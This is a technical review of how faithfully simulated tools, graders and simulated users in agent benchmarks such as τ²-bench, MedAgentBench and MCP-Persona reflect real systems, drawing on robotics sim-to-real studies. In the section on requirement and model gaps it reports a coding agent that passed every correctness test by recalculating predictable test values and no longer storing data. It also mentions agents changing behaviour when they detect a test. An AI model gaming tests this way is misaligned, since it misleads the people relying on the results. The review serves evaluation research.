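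The regraded telephone-support scores were wrong. In some τ²-bench runs there is no simulated customer, and the agent also operates the phone. The regrading program identified these runs by the name of one agent, but four files used a closely related agent with a different name. The program therefore left the phone's tools out of the simulator. Every replayed call to those tools failed, but the program only printed warnings and still produced a score. One file's score fell from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

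Changing the kind of grader can have a similar effect to changing versions. Masters and colleagues graded the same τ-bench traces twice, once by database state and once by matching tool calls. The scores differed by up to 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. The comparison had no expert verdicts, so it doesn't show which order was right.

Terminal-Bench's repairs were less disruptive overall. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96. But individual scores changed by up to 12 points, and some agents moved three places. The stronger agents generally gained more, because most of the repaired tasks were hard and weak agents still couldn't do them. Subtracting a fixed amount from every new score therefore wouldn't make the new scores comparable with the old ones.

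### What to publish with a score

Most of these errors produced believable numbers, so a reader couldn't have found them from the score alone. A few practices would make them easier to find:

- Name the versions of the tasks, grader, simulator, harness and models, with the date of the run. *ClawProBench* (2026) also publishes hashes of its tasks and checking code, so that anyone can confirm they have the same files. A provider may still change a model without changing its name.
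- Use a fresh environment for each run, and a separate one for the reference calls. Rerun the reference solution regularly, since a failure may mean that a package or service has changed.
- Report the share of runs that the grader scored. "30% passed, 51% graded" would have warned HAL's readers not to compare the two harnesses.
- Repeat the runs, and report how many there were and how much the scores varied. If a model is the judge, judge some saved traces repeatedly as well.
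- When regrading old runs, publish the verdicts that changed. Liu suggests that the program should stop if too many replayed results differ from the recorded ones, which would have prevented the false telephone-support scores.

All of this is easier if the traces are kept. Masters and colleagues propose publishing each score with a "rollout card" that contains the full record of the runs, the scoring rule and a list of anything left out. Liu adds that each recorded action should have a label showing whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader took it. Even a complete trace may not be enough for every purpose. Chen tried to test AppWorld's grader the same way as τ-bench's, but couldn't rebuild the reference state from its logs.

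Corrections also need to reach people who have already copied the data. HAL's maintainers confirmed Liu's findings within five weeks and added notices to the website, including one saying that the leaderboard had counted costs twice for many runs. But the scores and traces in the archive are unchanged, and someone who downloaded them earlier won't see the notices. Liu recommends including a list of known errors in the dataset. τ²-bench now shows results from version 2.0 on a separate page from older ones, with a warning not to compare them.

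## What it means for a simulator to be faithful enough

A score can be the same on every run and still be wrong about the real system. Li and colleagues note in their survey of agent environments that a task may run smoothly in a simulator whose tools behave differently from the real ones. No simulator copies the real system completely, so a tester has to know which differences can change a verdict.

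### When a verdict carries over

Let s be a state of the real shop, and let h be a map that turns it into the corresponding simulated state. In practice, h could be a script that copies the shop's records and drops any field the simulator doesn't have. T is now the real shop's transition and T′ the simulator's. Call a returns the result o(s, a) in the real shop and o′(h(s), a) in the simulator, and the checks on the final state are c and c′. If the test starts from h(s₀), the simulated verdict is sure to match the real one when three conditions hold for every state s and call a:

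1. h(T(s, a)) = T′(h(s), a). Making the call in the real shop and then copying the records gives the same simulated state as copying the records first and then making the call in the simulator. In mathematical terms, the call commutes with h.
2. o(s, a) is equivalent to o′(h(s), a). The agent would act the same way after seeing either result.
3. c(s) = c′(h(s)). The check gives the same answer on a real state and on its simulated copy.

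The proof goes one call at a time. The agent starts with the same request in the simulator and the real system, so it makes the same first call. The two states still correspond afterwards, and the agent has seen equivalent results, so it makes the same second call, and so on. After n calls the real system is in state sₙ and the simulator is in state h(sₙ), and the check gives the same answer on both. A simulated customer's replies have to be equivalent too, since the agent also acts on those.

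When transitions are random, the rule about them applies to probabilities instead of single outcomes. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the rule in this form and adds that rewards must match. It proves that the average reward then carries over exactly for any agent that acts only on the simplified state.

The hardest part of fidelity to guarantee is that a language model agent will get the same results in the simulator as in the real environment, because one different word can change the rest of a run, and an agent that detects signs of a test may change its behaviour. A faithful simulator can therefore only be required to produce each outcome with about the same probability as the real environment.

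### The packed order

Suppose the warehouse has already packed order 18. The real service does not allow a packed order to be cancelled, but the simulator has no field for packing, so it lists the order as pending and allows the cancellation.

In the real shop, `cancel_order(18)` returns a refusal and changes nothing, so the copied record still reads "pending". In the simulator, the same call returns a success message and the record reads "cancelled". The transitions don't commute with h, and the results aren't equivalent. In the simulator, the agent tells the customer that the order is cancelled. It passes the state check, because the reference calls lead to the same simulated state, and it also passes an exact match. In the real shop, an agent that reported success without reading the refusal would leave the customer with a parcel she didn't want. The test can't distinguish that agent from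 one that would have noticed the refusal and offered a return.

Fixing this requires a new field in the simulator. The map h sends packed and unpacked orders to the same simulated state, so rewriting `cancel_order` alone would not let it distinguish them.

In *MIRAGE*, Zhang (2026) describes a similar error in ordinary software testing. The payment service in a demonstration shop declines charges above $100. Stand-ins for the service, built from recorded traffic, approved a charge of $100.01 because the recordings included no declined charges.

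### What a simulator can leave out

The simulator can omit some details without breaking any of the conditions. For example, h can drop an item's shelf number if no tool returns it, no rule depends on it and no check reads it.

The conditions are also stricter than a test needs, because they cover every state and every call, including those that no plausible run would reach. A simulator might mishandle refunds in foreign currencies without causing a wrong verdict in a test where all the customers pay in dollars.

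*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, simulates services from their documentation and leaves out undocumented business rules. Its tasks require only operations that the simulators implement, so every task can be solved in the simulator, but an undocumented rule could still block the same solution in the real service.

Which runs are plausible depends on the agent. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) study a related problem, in which an agent plans with a simplified model of its environment. They call two models equivalent for a given set of behaviours and value functions (estimates of how good each state is) if planning with either model gives the same results. As the set grows, fewer models are equivalent to the real environment, until only an exact one is left. By the same reasoning, a simulator that was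 good enough for earlier agents may not be good enough for one that tries calls they never made.

### Weaker standards, and what each is good for

A tester who can't establish the full conditions can aim for less. The table runs from the strictest standard to the loosest.

| Standard | What has to agree | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts | The verdict on each run that agents actually produce | Ruling out harm, if the runs include the dangerous situations |
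| Same average | Each agent's pass rate | Estimating success after deployment |
| Same ranking | The order of the agents | Comparing models |

Each standard implies the ones below it, but not the reverse. A simulator that adds 20 points to every agent's score preserves the ranking and gets every average wrong. As with graders, opposite errors can cancel out in an average. Even when an agent scores well in both simulation and the real world, it can behave differently in each. In *X2Real* (2026), a robotics benchmark, a robot put a spoon into a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones, but "in different ways".

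A simulator is faithful enough for choosing between two models if it ranks them correctly. Estimating how often an agent will succeed in the real shop requires an accurate average success rate on tasks that resemble the shop's real requests.

A biased simulator can still help with that estimate if the tester measures the bias. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a small number of tasks both ways and use them to correct a large number of simulated runs:

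estimate = simulated average + average of (real − simulated) on the paired tasks.

Suppose an agent passes 80% of 1,000 simulated tasks. The tester also runs 50 other tasks both ways, and the agent passes 78% in the simulator and 70% in reality. The simulator overstated success by 8 points on those tasks, so the estimate of the real pass rate is 80 − 8 = 72%. In their robot experiments, this method reduced the number of real trials needed for an equally precise estimate by 20% to 25%. They also give an example in which the simulator was too inaccurate to reduce the number at all. For a shop, the paired runs would have to involve real orders, which is easier to accept for lookups than for payments.

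An average score does little to rule out harm. If one request in 200 concerns a packed order, a simulator can mishandle all of those requests and still produce an average within half a percentage point of the true one. Agreement with the real system on past runs is better evidence, but the next agent may do something that no earlier agent did. For destructive tools, a tester would do better to compare each simulated tool with the real one in every kind of state where its behaviour changes, such as orders that are pending, packed, shipped, already cancelled or owned by someone else.

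### How small errors build up

A simulator that is nearly always right about one call can often be wrong about a whole run. If a run has 20 calls that matter, and each independently behaves as the real one would with probability 0.98, the chance that all of them do is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If a simulator gets each call right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, about a third of 20-call runs will contain at least one error. For a run of 44 calls, the average length of GPT-5.4's runs on AutomationBench, the chance of having no errors falls to 41%. To get all 20 calls right in 95% of runs, the simulator would need to get each call right 99.74% of the time.

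The calculation that gives 0.67 assumes that every call has the same error rate and that errors are independent. Real errors often cluster, because one missing rule affects every call that depends on it. The share of runs without errors would be 98% if all the errors fell in the same 2% of runs, and 60% if no run had more than one.

It also counts differences, many of which are harmless, rather than wrong verdicts. Zhang's own simulator, a language model that reads the service's source code, returned only acceptable values in 93% of test scenarios. In a separate trial, eight tests of whole programs all had the same outcome with the simulator as with the real services, but eight tests are too few to rule out a true agreement rate as low as 69%.

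Other differences make later calls wrong too. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, point out that when a language model simulates the tools from the conversation so far, its early mistakes become part of the history it uses to work out later answers.

*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* gives a worst-case limit that doesn't need independence. Let ε be the largest mismatch between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state, and γ the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. If the rewards themselves match, the error in an agent's total reward, as a share of the largest possible total, is at most

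γε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95, the limit is 19ε. It is usually far too pessimistic, but it shows why long tasks need more accurate simulators than short ones.

### The dimensions of fidelity

A simulator can be accurate in one respect and inaccurate in another. The table gives an example from the shop for each kind of difference.

| Dimension | How the simulated shop might differ from the real one |
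|---|---|
| Interface | It accepts an order number written as text, which the real service rejects |
| State changes | Cancelling an order doesn't put the item back in stock |
| Error messages | It returns "error" where the real service explains that the order is packed |
| Permissions | The agent can open any customer's orders |
| Hidden state | It has no fraud score, which blocks some address changes in the real shop |
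| Time and concurrency | Nobody packs the order between the agent's lookup and its cancellation |
| Scale and clutter | Each customer has three orders and the agent has five tools, instead of 300 and 80 |

The interface is the easiest part of a simulator to check. *ClawsBench* (2026) compared its imitations of Gmail, Slack and three other services with responses captured from real accounts, fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real interfaces. But a simulator with a correct interface can still behave unlike the real service. Zhang notes that a stand-in generated from a payment service's specification approves every properly formed request, whatever the card or the amount.

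The imitation websites in *CUA-Gym* (2026) deliberately leave out sign-in and use fixed substitutes for payments and sharing between accounts. These simplifications are reasonable for testing whether an agent can find its way around a website, but they make the sites a poor test of whether it shares a file with the wrong person.

Time is hard to simulate because the real state changes even when the agent does nothing. The warehouse may pack order 18 after `get_order` has returned "pending", so that the agent's next request is refused. A simulator in which only the agent acts will never produce that refusal. Real calls can also time out or only partly succeed. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, suggest adding such failures to tests at adjustable rates, along with typing errors and tools with misleadingly similar names.

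They also cite a study in which users made the same requests in several languages. Models often chose the right tool but filled in the values in the user's language, which the tool couldn't accept. Qwen3-Next-80B's error rate was 5.5% in English and 46.5% in Chinese, while GPT-5's was 13.5% and 28.5%. A test with only English-speaking customers would therefore rank Qwen3-Next-80B above GPT-5, which is the wrong order for a shop whose customers write in Chinese.

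### Simulated and real scores in robotics

Robotics researchers have for years measured fidelity by testing the same robots in simulation and in reality and correlating the scores. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) argue that a simulator should be judged mainly by whether it predicts real results, and less by how realistic it looks. They scanned a room with cardboard obstacles and built a copy of it in Habitat, a widely used simulator. They then ran nine navigation models on the same routes in both the room and the copy, for 810 runs in total.

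With the settings of a 2019 public competition, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but real success rates varied widely. On a second score that rewards short paths, 9 of the 36 pairs of models changed order between the simulator and the real world.

Much of the problem came from the simulator letting the robot slide along walls it hit, which the trained models had learned to use as a shortcut. The real robot stopped on contact. After the researchers turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.84 and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. Adding random errors to the robot's movements, which sounds more realistic, didn't help.

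The 0.84 correlation is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings that maximized it on the same nine models. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. The sliding closely resembles the packed order, since in both cases the simulator allows something that wouldn't work in reality.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, applied the idea to robot arms. Their simulator, SIMPLER, aims only to be "realistic enough" to preserve comparisons between models. They point out that an ordinary correlation can mislead. It drops if simulated scores rise unevenly with real ones, even when the ranking is perfect, and it swings with small errors when all the models are about equally good. So they added a measure of how much the ranking mistakes matter. If Rᵢ is model i's real success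 rate, and v(i, j) is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| when the simulator puts models i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, then

MMRV = (1/N) Σ maxⱼ v(i, j), summed over all N models i.

MMRV stands for mean maximum rank violation, and lower is better. Suppose three models really succeed 30%, 50% and 52% of the time. A simulator that swaps the order of the last two has an MMRV of 0.013, while one that swaps the first two has an MMRV of 0.133. A plain rank correlation would treat these mistakes as equal.

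On three groups of tasks with six models, SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056. More realism didn't always help. Putting a photograph of the real room behind the simulated scene and matching the drawer's texture, but not the robot's, raised the MMRV from 0.087 to 0.142. Matching the robot's texture as well lowered it to 0.050.

Later results are mixed. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results and 752 real attempts at picking up objects, but has less real data for opening and closing things. X2Real's correlation is 0.96 for general handling tasks and 0.74 for all its tasks. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the model being tested. One model did very badly at a simulated task but often succeeded at the real one.

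*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer models in three simulators and on real robots. SIMPLER's average correlation with the real-robot results was 0.40, against 0.79 for REALM, the best simulator. This doesn't refute the earlier figure for SIMPLER, because the robot and tasks differed from those in the original study and only five models were tested. But it suggests that the correlation depends on the models and tasks as well as the simulator. The third simulator, VLA-Arena, ranked the models in the same order as the real-robot tests when the researchers reworded the instructions, but did no better than chance when they changed the lighting or blurred the image.

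The study also compared why models failed in simulation and on real robots. Unfamiliar objects hurt performance most on real robots. REALM reproduced this result, but SIMPLER did not test unfamiliar objects. A similar comparison for the shop would check whether the same kinds of request cause failures in the simulator and with real customers.

Researchers have begun to make such comparisons for tool-using agents. *MCP-Persona* (2026) directly tests the conditions above by making the same calls to real and simulated tools from matching states. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds that simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones.

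### Requirement gaps and model gaps

Even a perfect simulator can't correct a check that tests for the wrong thing. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, separate the two problems with an example from programming. Someone asked a coding agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves and retrieves values by name. The new version was about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each one on request.

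The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. The model gap is the difference between the test conditions and the real world, where values don't follow a pattern. ("Model" here means a model of the environment, not a language model.) Closing one gap doesn't close the other. Unpredictable test values would have caught this shortcut, but the written requirements would still have been incomplete.

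In the shop, the packed order is a model gap. If the grader has no rule that the agent must wait for the customer's agreement, that is a requirement gap, and an agent that didn't wait would still pass in an exact copy of the real shop. Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, in which the test doesn't enforce its own written requirements, as in Chen's reset bug. A correct proof or a better test can close an evaluation gap, at least in principle.

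They argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed. People often discover what they want only when they see a result they dislike. For the model gap, reasoning inside a simulator can't show that the simulator includes everything important. Tests on the real system can't cover every rare or dangerous condition, and the system may change afterward. The exceptions are narrow, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where a tester can list all 65,536 pairs of inputs.

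A shop's tools lie in between. Their rules are finite, and if the shop's own programmers build the simulator, they can run the real `cancel_order` code on a copy of the database. That removes most errors in the rules, but the simulator can still differ from the real shop in its data, timing and outside services such as the payment company. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes having people approve the requirements and continually correcting the model with evidence from live use. The shop could add a new test whenever the real service refuses a request that the simulator would have accepted.

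### Whether call matching avoids the problem

Simulator errors can affect call matching even though it never inspects the simulated state, because in a task of several steps the agent acts on results that the simulator supplies. With the packed order, the false success message ends the run after the five reference calls. A real refusal might have led a good agent to make a sixth call to arrange a return, and the matcher would then have compared a different trace.

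Replacing the simulator with fixed answers doesn't help much. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) rejects them because the right answer often depends on the customer's records, the company's policy and what has already happened in the conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a system that keeps no database and makes up each tool's answer during the conversation. These answers must still be consistent. If one lookup shows that order 17 belongs to the customer and the next shows that it belongs to someone else, a careful agent will stop, and the matcher will fail it for not changing the address.

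Exact matching can work with a less faithful simulator than a state check can, because a wrong state change affects the match only if a later result reveals the mistake to the agent. Liu, Hui and colleagues warn that a language model acting as the simulator can return the right message while recording the wrong change. Suppose it confirms that order 18 is cancelled but leaves the order pending. If the agent stops there, an exact match passes the run, but a state check fails it even though the agent acted correctly. If the agent looks the order up again, it will see "pending" and probably try to cancel a second time, and the exact match will fail the run too.

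## How faithful simulated tools and simulated users are

How often a simulator makes such mistakes depends on what produces its responses. Programmers write some simulated tools by hand. For others, a language model either writes code that imitates a real service or generates each response while the agent works. The simulated user is usually a language model too. Researchers have tested all four kinds of simulator, but seldom against the same standard.

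### Hand-written tools and their descriptions

A hand-written tool behaves consistently, but it may not match its description. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, looked for such mismatches in 34 tools that are supposed to change data. The tools came from the benchmarks τ²-bench, MedAgentBench (patient records), AgentDojo (security) and MM-ToolSandbox (tasks involving images).

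The researchers treated each tool's description as a contract. For example, if the description says a phone company's tool works only on active lines, the contract has a clause requiring the tool to refuse a suspended line. For three of the benchmarks, a program called each tool from a fresh state, compared the state before and after, and reported any clause the tool violated. The researchers checked MedAgentBench by reading its code. They defined six classes of violation.

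| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success but changes nothing | MedAgentBench's tools never write to the patient's record |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts when it should refuse | A τ²-bench tool adds data to a suspended phone line |
| Ignored argument | A value the agent supplies has no effect | AgentDojo's car-rental tool doesn't store the end time |
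| Partial effect | Only some of the promised changes happen | An event cancelled in AgentDojo still appears in the calendar |
| Broken invariant | Permitted calls lead to an impossible state | Only in faults the researchers planted |
| Reset leak | Changes survive a reset | Only in faults the researchers planted |

The main audit confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader. The clearest case is MedAgentBench, where an agent's request to write to a patient's record is never stored. The simulator only checks the request's format and replies that it was "accepted and executed successfully". This design is deliberate and documented in the MedAgentBench paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The grader accepts the success message as evidence of the write and checks what the agent sent.

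The benchmark's "action success rate" ranged from 0% to 71% across 12 models. It measures whether agents send the right request, so it is a form of call matching. It can be useful, but it doesn't show that any record changed. An agent that rereads the record to check its work will also find the old value, and may repeat a correct call.

A defect changes a score only if agents run into it. One simulated tool adds data to a phone line. Its description requires the line to be active, but the code that checks this was disabled. In one trial, the tool added 40 GB to a suspended line and billed the customer $80. The full file contains 2,285 telephone-support tasks, of which the benchmark's paper used about 114. In 1,135 of the 2,285, the grader reads data that this defect could change, but no reference solution adds data to a suspended line.

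To test what happens when an agent triggers the defect, Bellibatlu and colleagues altered 1,120 reference solutions so that each suspended the line, topped it up and then reactivated it. The grader passed all 1,120 runs with the defective tool and failed all of them with a repaired one. The defect can therefore change a verdict, but the test doesn't show how often it has, because the researchers designed every run to trigger it.

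AgentDojo is the only benchmark for which the audit gives a rate. At least 5 of its 25 data-changing tools broke their contracts. One can make a scheduled payment repeat but can't stop it repeating, and reports an update either way. The true number may well be higher, because the checking program caught only 11 of 51 faults planted in real tools. In most of the misses, none of its trial calls triggered the fault, though some of the faults may have had no effect. The audit can't give a rate for the other benchmarks because the researchers included τ²-bench and MedAgentBench for defects they already knew about, and examined only five tools from MM-ToolSandbox.

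A tool can also satisfy its contract and still differ from the real service. A simulated `cancel_order` that ignores packing would pass this audit if its description never mentioned packing. Tests written from documentation have a similar limit. *MultiVerse* runs 33,000 such tests on its 809 tools, covering 88% of the code. The tests are good evidence that the tools work as their programmers intended, but the programmers may have misunderstood the service. ClawsBench's comparison with responses from real accounts is better evidence of fidelity.

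### Code modelled on a real service

*MCP-Persona* bases its simulators on recordings of real services. It covers personal and workplace applications, where testing on real accounts would expose private messages and calendars.

1. People write valid calls for each tool, and the researchers run them on the real service with test accounts.
2. A language model alters these calls so that they should fail, for example by leaving out a required value or combining values that contradict each other. The researchers run these too.
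3. A language model studies the recorded responses and writes Python code that imitates them and stores any changes for later calls.

The failed calls are important because documentation often leaves out hidden limits and says little about errors.

The researchers then tested their simulator of Lark, a workplace application with chat and calendars. They took 50 real interactions with its 14 tools, 25 successful and 25 failed, and made the same calls in the simulator. Before each call, they worked out from the recording what the account must have contained and put those records into the simulator.

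Without that step, the comparison would have mixed up missing data with wrong rules. Suppose the real shop accepts `cancel_order(18)`, but the simulator has no order 18 and reports an error. The mismatch doesn't show whether the simulator handles cancellations correctly. An empty simulator could also match the real shop by accident, for example if the shop rejects the call because order 18 has shipped and the simulator rejects it because it can't find the order.

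Rebuilding the state also has limits, because a recording contains only part of what the real system stores. If a fraud score affected a decision but never appeared in a recorded response, the researchers couldn't have restored it.

They compared the simulator with another that a language model had written from documentation alone.

| Simulator | Real successes that also succeeded | Real failures that also failed | Agreement |
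|---|---|---|---|
| From documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% |
| From recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% |

The recordings made a large difference. The simulator based on documentation rejected more than half of the valid calls, and a coin toss would have agreed with the real service about 50% of the time. The 94% comes from only 50 interactions with one application, so the true rate for that application could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%, and other applications were not tested.

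The simulator built from recordings also matched the wording of the responses more closely, scoring 0.87 on METEOR, a measure of text overlap, compared with 0.32 for the other simulator. This is limited evidence of fidelity, because a small difference in wording can matter a lot. "Order 17 has been cancelled" and "Order 18 has been cancelled" differ by one character, but one of them describes a serious mistake. Two systems can also return identical messages without having stored the same change.

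The Lark test checks only whether the results are equivalent, but the formal standard of fidelity also requires corresponding state changes. This gap matters because *MCP-Persona* grades some tasks by the records the agent has changed. A stronger test would read the real account after each call and compare its records with the simulator's.

If a service's source code is public, a model can translate it instead of studying recordings. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis*, did this with more than 1,000 code repositories for real Model Context Protocol servers. The model wrote both the Python version of each tool and the tests it had to pass. If a tool failed, the model could simplify its internal logic as long as it kept the same input and output formats. A tool can therefore lose one of the original's rules and still look right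 to an agent. That may be acceptable for practice tasks, the purpose of this work. Anyone using such a tool to test agents should first run the same calls on the original server.

### Language models acting as tools

A language model can simulate any tool that has a text description, without anyone writing code for it. Liu and colleagues built EnvSimBench to measure how well models do this, one call at a time. Each of its 400 samples gives the model the complete state before a call, the call itself and the tool's code. The model has to predict the response and every change to the state. The researchers got the correct answers by running the real code, rather than relying on the judgment of a model or person.

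The table shows how often seven models predicted the whole state correctly, with the results for one of them, GPT-5.4, in more detail.

| Changes made by the call | Samples | State correct, all seven models | GPT-5.4: state correct | GPT-5.4: response correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% | 100% | 71% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 60% | 84% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 20% | 76% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 36% | 82% |
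| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 24% | 70% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 2% | 74% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 8% | 74% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 26% | 74% |

Models nearly always got the state right after lookups and failed calls, which change nothing. They got it right only 10% to 23% of the time on the 300 calls that did change something. The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive changes, such as marking ten consecutive dates as unavailable.

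GPT-5.4's two columns show that the wording of a response is poor evidence about the state. The model got the state wrong in 49 of the 50 samples with five changes, but in 73% of those it still gave exactly the right response, so an agent would have had no sign of the error.

Some of the errors would be harmless in a test. Models can't predict the exact time a tool runs or a random identifier it creates, and a sensible state check would ignore both. But GPT-5.4 failed 202 of the 250 samples with three or more changes, and only 28% of those failures involved such values. Even if all of these were harmless, it would still have been wrong in 58% of the samples.

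Models also invented rules. In one sample, an agent recorded three wildlife sightings about 12 days apart, and the real code accepted them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although one was 38.75, which is valid. In another sample, DeepSeek refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. A good agent could fail a test because of an error like this.

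More reasoning raised DeepSeek's score on the state-changing calls from 10% to 19% but left GPT-5.4's at 23%. A small model that the researchers trained for the task predicted 45% of all the states correctly, while the best of the seven models predicted 42%. The small model predicted only 2% of the states with five changes correctly. Newer models may do better.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models for a less demanding purpose, letting an agent rehearse its calls in a simulator before making them for real. Fixed rules check the format of each call, and a helper model checks whether the values make sense. For example, an agent might enter "Apple Inc." where a stock-price tool needs the ticker AAPL. The rules caught every formatting error. The helper caught 63% to 71% of errors in meaning, depending on the model, and none of the three models tested rejected a correct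 value. If the helper misses an error like the one with the ticker, the simulator may return a believable price for a call that the real service would reject.

A simulator that catches two-thirds of such errors is still useful for practice, because the agent then has to do the task with the benchmark's own tools. On BFCL's basic longer conversations, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61% to 72% when it could practise in Gecko first. If the simulator judged the final result, the third of errors it misses could be scored as successes.

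*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ToolEmu, an earlier system that used model-run tools to look for dangerous behaviour. A model simulates the tools, so the tester doesn't have to program each one first. If an agent empties a simulated bank account, a person can read the trace and judge whether the same thing could happen at a real bank. A false alarm wastes only that person's time. A clean result is weaker evidence than a confirmed failure, because the simulator may never have produced the situation in which the agent would do harm.

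### Why model-run tools lose track of the state

EnvSimBench gives the model a correct state before every call. Many simulators instead give it only the conversation so far, so it must infer the current state from earlier calls and responses. This gets harder as a run goes on.

A tool's response usually describes only part of what the call did. "Order 18 is cancelled" doesn't mention that the item is back in stock or that the shop owes a refund. The model simulating the tool has to infer those changes if the agent asks about them 20 calls later. EnvSimBench suggests that models often miss such side effects even right after the call. For calls that changed three or more things and should have created a new record, 68% to 79% of the incorrect states that models produced were missing that record.

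The model's early mistakes also stay in the conversation and can lead to more. To reduce these errors, Gecko gives the model a short written summary of the state, which a model updates after every call. Without the summary, GPT-4o's accuracy after rehearsal fell from 72% to 68%. But because a model writes the summary, the summary can be wrong too. Storing the state in a database and having ordinary code apply each change would prevent the simulator from losing stored information, but a model could still choose the wrong change.

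Some information, such as an airline's free seats or a customer's old orders, exists only in a database, and a model that has never seen the database can only make it up. For τ²-bench, Zhang and colleagues therefore sent lookups to the benchmark's own database and simulated only the calls that change data. A shop could do the same with its real records, since lookups don't change them. The simulator would then have to add its simulated changes to the results of later lookups.

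### Simulated users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* is the largest comparison between simulated and real users. In the study, 451 people played the customer in τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks, with three people attempting each task, and 31 simulators played the customer in the same tasks. Every run used GPT-5.2 as the agent and τ-bench's own grader, so only the customer changed.

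The agent passed 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It passed more often with most general-purpose models in that role, up to 77.8%. Differences in the customers' messages may explain the gap. The table compares people with GPT-4o, a typical simulator.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain polite words | 15.3% | 49.0% |
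| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In a task to return an air purifier, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and a real participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the user, answered the same question in full sentences, added that it didn't know the order number, and finished in three turns. Simulators also tended to respond to the agent's mistakes with a polite suggestion, while people were more likely to complain or repeat themselves.

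The researchers conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". The higher pass rates support this, but the study doesn't isolate which habit made the tasks easier. Four models trained to imitate people had the opposite effect, with pass rates below 63.6%. The researchers attribute this to trouble following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

The human figure is also somewhat uncertain. The participants were paid to play a role, so they may have been more patient or less careful than customers with their own money at stake. A language model also screened the conversations for quality. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it was more likely to reject short or irritable conversations, the remaining ones would make people look more like the simulators than they are.

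*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users can either understate or overstate an agent's success rate. The study used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, chosen by how often GPT-4o had passed them in five attempts while acting as both agent and customer. There were three tasks for each number of passes from zero to five, so its average was 50%. When people in the United States played the customer, the same agent averaged 45.2%. It passed 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, but only 39.0% at those it had passed three times out of five.

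Part of the difference on the hardest tasks is probably chance. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so some tasks with no passes weren't impossible. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, since GPT-4o passed 68% of all the shop tasks in simulation and the pass rate on new attempts would tend to rise towards that average.

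An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the customer model. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two developers testing the same agent with different simulated customers could therefore report scores about nine points apart.

Real customers vary even more, and a single simulated customer can't reveal how the agent's success rate differs between groups. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second comes from only 22 people.

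Asking a simulator to act more like a person can make it less like one overall. In a 50-task trial in the first study, researchers told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

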